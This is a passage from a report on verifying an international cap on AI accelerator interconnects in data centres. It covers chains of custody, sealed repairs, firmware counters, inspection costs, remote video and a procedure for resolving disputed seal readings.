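Shutting down a server and moving its board gives the host an opportunity to cheat. Suppose the host had replaced accelerator 4417 with an uncapped chip and kept the original. If it could put the original back between the shutdown and the test, the fingerprint would match, the links would stay within the cap, and the inspection would miss the violation.

The host must have no unobserved time with the server once it knows which one the inspectors have chosen. The inspectors therefore watch the server from the moment the two sides reveal its location, through the shutdown and the wait for the memory to empty, until the board reaches the test machine. If the host insisted on a 24-hour disk wipe before letting the inspectors near the server, it would have time to make a swap. Removing the disks in front of the inspectors avoids this delay.

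The host might also restore every altered machine before the draw. If each swap took half an hour, ten teams of technicians could replace all 78 bridges in about four hours. New START tied its inspections to the items present when the host began restricting movements. A data centre would need the same rule, but the host would have to get much less warning. Inspectors would have to arrive within an hour or two of announcing the visit, or use cameras and seals that were already in place.

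Watching the exits would help less than it does at a chemical plant, because a technician could carry an accelerator out in a bag or leave it under a shroud in the next room. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a site, but exempts people and their private cars. Inspectors would therefore need the right to have the technicians who handle the board searched, and to look under any cover within reach of the chosen server before the shutdown begins.

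Even with close observation, inspectors cannot catch a host that restores approved firmware as part of an ordinary shutdown, so a firmware cap would still need a permanent counter of firmware changes. A traffic limiter at the edge of the pod avoids this problem because inspectors can check it while the accelerators are running, without opening a server.

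## Custody, repairs and disputed findings over a year of inspections

An inspector who tests an accelerator learns little about what the host does to it afterwards. To keep relying on the test result, inspectors need a chain of custody, which is a continuous record of who has held each accelerator and what they did to it. Repairs are the hardest part to record. In the hypothetical data centre, technicians might break about 500 seals a year for legitimate reasons, and a cheating host would need only 78 of those openings to fit a bridge in every pod.

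No state appears to have tried such a scheme on accelerators. The failure rates below come from working data centres, but the inspection times and costs are illustrative assumptions.

### From the factory to disposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an international body could keep track of chips with a built-in compliance processor. Most of the measures would also suit capped accelerators. Representatives of each bloc would watch production, and the factory would ship devices in tamper-evident packaging. A registry would record who owns each device.

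They would also test about one finished device in 1,000 in depth, or ten from an order of 10,000. If the factory had altered 78 of the boards, the chance that those ten included an altered one would be less than 8 per cent. Random allocation may help more. Aarne and Petrie would assign devices to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors could also assign devices at random to slots inside the data centre. If 78 altered boards were spread at random across the 78 pods, more than a third of the pods would get none.

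| Step | Evidence | Who holds it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Test results, first fingerprint and photographs | Maker and inspectors, then a jointly sealed safe at the site | A factory that works for the host |
| Transport | Numbered seals, crate list and journey times | Each side has a copy | The host opens a crate and forges the seal |
| Installation | Map of slots, second fingerprint, server seal | The joint safe | A hidden device added before the server is closed |
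| Routine visit | Seal readings, link tests, limiter logs | The joint safe; inspectors take away only the results | Anything the host restores before the visit |
| Repair | Repair log, broken seal, failed board, number of the spare | The host until the next visit, then both sides | A technician alone with an open server |
| Firmware update | Digest of the approved version, permanent counter | Both sides have the digest; the counter is in the device | A flaw in the approved version |
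| Disposal | Final fingerprint and record of destruction | Both sides | The host declares a working board dead |

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices should log when they are switched off, and that owners should have to explain the gaps. Editing a fuse would probably take days, so a long gap would deserve attention. Operators restart servers so often that short gaps would be too common to investigate.

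### How many seals repairs would break

Restarting a server does not break its seal, so the important number is how often a fault requires someone to open the server. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of training failures in ByteDance data and 73 per cent in a study of 256 accelerators.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. At that rate, the hypothetical data centre, with 10,000 accelerators at eight per server, would have about 1,050 interruptions a year. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a higher rate for a cluster of 504 newer B200s, which had 17 failures in 55 days. This would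 be about 2,200 failures a year for 10,000 accelerators.

Replacements are much rarer. *SAKURAONE* (2026) covers three months at a Japanese cluster of 800 accelerators. Operators recorded 21 faults, only three of which required the vendor to replace hardware: a GPU tray, an NVLink module and a network transceiver. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would need 150 replacements a year, but with only three events the number could be from about 30 to 440. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher rate from IBM, whose hardware failed at 2 to 5 per cent a month and often needed vendor repair. If that rate is per server, the hypothetical site would have 300 to 750 failures a year.

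A planning figure of 500 openings a year, or about ten broken seals a week, is within IBM's range and matches the 5 per cent failure rate assumed for accelerators in earlier examples. Inspectors would break about seven more seals a week, because testing 32 accelerators a month means opening servers 384 times a year.

A cap at the edge of each pod would require far fewer repairs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites monthly failure rates at Alibaba of 0.057 per cent for the links between servers and their rack switches, and 0.051 per cent for the switches. If limiters and their cables were as reliable, 78 limiters and 78 cables would have about one failure a year in total.

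Repairs also tend to involve the same few machines. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A host could hide an alteration in a server that often breaks down, so inspectors should test repaired servers more often than others. They should still test some of the others, or the host would alter those instead.

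Error records can help inspectors judge whether a repair was necessary. Nvidia's driver reports faults as numbered codes, and Lablup lists the standard remedy for each. The most common fault at its cluster, an NVLink error, normally requires only a reset, so a host that opened a server after a single such error would need to explain why. However, operators also withdrew servers that had only become slow, a fault that may produce no code. An honest host will therefore sometimes be unable to prove that an accelerator it replaced was faulty.

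### Three rules for repairs

The strictest rule would let technicians open a server only when inspectors are present. If two inspectors came once a week, they could watch ten half-hour repairs in a day. Including two days of travel per visit, this would take 312 inspector-days a year. A broken server would wait three and a half days on average, so the host would lose about 0.4 per cent of its computing. The loss might often be smaller, because vendor replacements at *SAKURAONE* took days to weeks anyway.

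A second rule would let the host make repairs alone, but only with spares that inspectors had already fingerprinted and sealed. A stock of about 60 accelerators should last a month, but the host might want many more in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with failures. For 10,000 accelerators that is 500 to 2,000 more, and inspectors would have to enrol them all.

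Sealed spares protect only the replacement part. While the server is open, the technician could also swap one of the other seven accelerators or add a hidden network card. At 500 openings a year, a host could get the 78 it needed in about two months.

The third rule would require the host to hand over every failed board. Without this rule, the host could keep 500 supposedly dead accelerators a year, enough to fill almost four pods if many still worked. It could also practise fuse edits on them. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

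Requiring the host to return failed boards could also help inspectors find bridges, because bridges break down too. If each of the 78 bridges had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 98 per cent. The host would then have to hand over an altered board, explain why one was missing, or damage it badly enough to hide the alteration. Inspectors would benefit only if they examined the returned boards closely, starting with any that arrived burnt or broken.

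The second and third rules work best together, because they account for what goes into the server and what comes out. A camera facing the open server would close some of the remaining gap. The parties could reserve the first rule for limiter repairs, since inspectors would have to attend only about one a year.

### Firmware updates and new models

Freezing the firmware would be the easiest way to keep a baseline valid, but a host could not run a data centre that way for long. Salpekar and colleagues describe a fatal firmware bug that stopped storage drives from writing data. Cui and colleagues mention urgent security updates to accelerator drivers that require a full system restart.

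The parties could approve each firmware version before installation. The maker would give it to both sides, and they would test it on a few capped accelerators to check that every disabled link stayed down. Both would then record its digest. Inspectors would fingerprint a sample of accelerators before and after the update, in case the update changed their timing. The host could update half the pods first, so that a problem would not invalidate every baseline at once.

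The permanent counter in each device should then go up by exactly one. A higher count would mean the host had loaded something else in between. Current accelerators may lack a suitable counter, and without one inspectors could not rely on a firmware cap.

Urgent security fixes need a separate rule, because a host will not leave a classified system exposed for weeks while inspectors test a patch. The host could install the patch at once and give inspectors a copy the same day. Until inspectors finished testing it, the parties would count the patched accelerators as uncapped unless a limiter also confined them.

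Replacing the accelerators with newer ones raises a political problem as well as a technical one. A pod of 128 newer chips can train a larger AI model in the same time, so the agreed pod size may become too large. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate such thresholds continually.

Old accelerators can also remain useful for years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a model introduced in 2020, according to a blog post by Goedecke. An accelerator with a cap in its silicon stays capped when it leaves the site. If the cap was in the network, the host would be removing an unrestricted accelerator, so inspectors would need to watch its destruction or follow it to its next declared location.

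### The cost of one year

Suppose that inspectors make one unannounced visit to the data centre each month. They read the seals on 250 randomly chosen servers and all 78 limiters, and test every limiter. They also take 32 accelerators to the joint test machine. Over the year, this gives them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 78 bridges, if the test can detect them. Once a year they send five randomly chosen chips to a laboratory for dissection. The host makes its repairs with sealed spares and returns the failed boards.

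The table assumes that inspectors work in pairs and have six useful hours a day. It also assumes that one in 1,000 seal readings and one in 100 accelerator tests give a false alarm, or about eight false alarms a year.

| Task | Number in the year | Assumed effort | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading seals | 3,936 | 3 minutes per pair | 66 |
| Testing limiters | 936 | 10 minutes per pair | 52 |
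| Testing accelerators | 384 | 90 minutes per pair | 192 |
| Checking repairs and returned boards | 500 | 30 minutes per pair | 83 |
| Travel for a team of eight | 12 visits | 2 days per person | 192 |
| Investigating alarms | 8 | 5 inspector-days each | 40 |
| Dissecting chips | 5 | 20 analyst-days each | 100 |
| Total | | | 725 |

Each visit would last about four days. The host would lose the five dissected chips, and perhaps four more if handling broke 1 per cent of the boards that inspectors removed. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator and $2,000 per inspector-day, the year would cost about $1.7 million, or 0.6 per cent of the price of all 10,000 accelerators. Over five years, the scheme would cost about 3 per cent. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping verification below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.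 Setting up the scheme would take about 280 more inspector-days, if one inspector took ten minutes to record each accelerator's baseline.

If the limiters alone enforced the cap, inspectors could skip most of this work. Two people could check the 78 limiters and their seals in about three days a month, which comes to roughly 115 inspector-days a year with travel. They would need extra time to search for other routes out of the pods.

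### Visits and remote video

Travel takes up more than a quarter of the inspector-days, which makes remote video attractive. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares site visits with video inspections for checking whether exported chips are still where they should be. Visits are effective but expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk cases. In a video inspection, an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. This is cheaper, but the host can stage the scene or use AI to generate the video.

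A weekly two-hour video call by two inspectors would take about 35 inspector-days a year, which is less than a single monthly visit takes. The inspectors could ask a technician to go to a rack chosen at random, tilt a seal towards the light and trace a cable by hand. These requests would expose a recording, but they would be less effective against a duplicate room with genuine-looking racks or software that could alter live video convincingly.

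Inspectors could make faking harder by installing their own cameras, which sign each image with a secret key. The IAEA authenticates data from its unattended equipment to guard against faking. A signature would show that an image came from the camera, but not that the camera was pointed at the real rack. The host could still put a screen or a dummy server in front of the lens, so inspectors would have to check the camera's position and surroundings on their visits.

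A classified site might refuse to send live pictures abroad. The IAEA transmits data off-site only where the state has agreed. Its equipment can also send regular messages about its condition, so that inspectors learn of a breakdown early. A host that refuses live pictures might accept a short message that the camera was working, with the recordings kept in a jointly sealed box until the next visit.

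Between visits, video can show a switch or cable, but it cannot measure a link or identify a die. Avellar suggests starting with cheap remote checks and following up any anomaly with a video or on-site inspection. The same order would work here if a suspicious video could trigger a visit but a clean video never replaced one.

### When a seal reads wrong

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps that disclose progressively more until they can attribute the problem to technical error or malice. This is meant to guard against both easy excuses and false accusations, but Cankaya leaves the details open. IAEA practice supplies some of them. When a seal is broken, the agency checks the nuclear material itself rather than treating the broken seal as proof that material is gone.

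Suppose that in July a reader rejects the seal on server 612. The seal may have worn out, the reader may be faulty, a technician may have made a repair without reporting it, or the host may have altered an accelerator. The two sides could proceed as follows:

1. Inspectors try a second reader on the seal, and both readers on a seal they know to be good.
2. They isolate the server under a new seal, in view of a camera.
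3. Within a day, the host produces its repair log, camera recordings and count of spares.
4. The joint test machine checks all eight accelerators.
5. A laboratory examines the seal, with both sides present.
6. The parties record a finding within 60 days, the period in which the IAEA usually reports its inspection results to a state.

| Explanation | Second reader | Records | Accelerators | Seal in the laboratory |
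|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Rejects the seal | No sign of an opening | All match | Heat damage or fading, probably on nearby seals too |
| Reader error | Accepts the seal | No sign of an opening | All match | Undamaged |
| Undeclared repair | Probably rejects the seal | A missing part or an unexplained shutdown | All match, or one is an enrolled spare | Cut or replaced |
| Alteration | Probably rejects the seal | Possibly nothing, if the host falsified them | One fails, unless the test misses the change | Cut or replaced, unless the forgery is very good |

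Suppose the second reader also rejects the seal, the laboratory finds a cut, and all eight accelerators pass. The host then says a technician replaced a fan in May and forgot to report it. This could be true or a prepared excuse. Inspectors can ask for the old fan and the May recordings, but a host that prepared the excuse carefully might have both ready.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion is reasonable. Suppose that inspectors initially saw a 5 per cent chance that the host had put a bridge in every pod, and that they notice one defeated seal in 20. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the bad seal raises that chance to about 18 per cent. If the accelerator test recognises 80 per cent of alterations, eight passes lower it to about 8 per cent. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the cut in the seal rules out simple wear. A chance of this size is far too low to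 support an accusation, but it justifies further checks.

The parties could settle the case by replacing all eight accelerators with sealed spares and sending the old ones to a neutral laboratory, which would look for signs that someone had opened the packages. If it found none, the parties would record the case as an undeclared opening with no alteration found. The host would have broken a reporting rule and would pay for the eight accelerators. Inspectors would test more machines in the same pod at the next visit.

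Prompt reporting should count in a host's favor. IAEA rules require that the agency be notified by the fastest means available if someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency. A host that had reported the fan in May would have had a routine repair to explain. A host that refused to hand over the accelerators would be in a much worse position, since Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat non-cooperation as grounds for presuming a violation or as a violation in itself.

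Some cases will not end in either of Cankaya's two outcomes. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2022/63)* (2022) shows how long a finding can stay open. In November 2022, the agency was still seeking explanations for processed uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, including one where it had found them in 2019. An agreement on accelerators therefore needs a third possible finding, "unresolved", with fixed consequences. The server could count as uncapped and stay disconnected until the host replaced its accelerators. Losing eight accelerators for 60 days would reduce the host's annual computing by about 0.01 per cent, so an honest host could accept the loss without admitting anything.

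Inspectors should also count the explanations they accept. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, an honest host would average about four bad seals a year. Each might have a believable excuse, but ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one year in 100. The parties could agree that ten bad seals in a year would automatically trigger a much larger inspection, without anyone first having to accuse the host of cheating.
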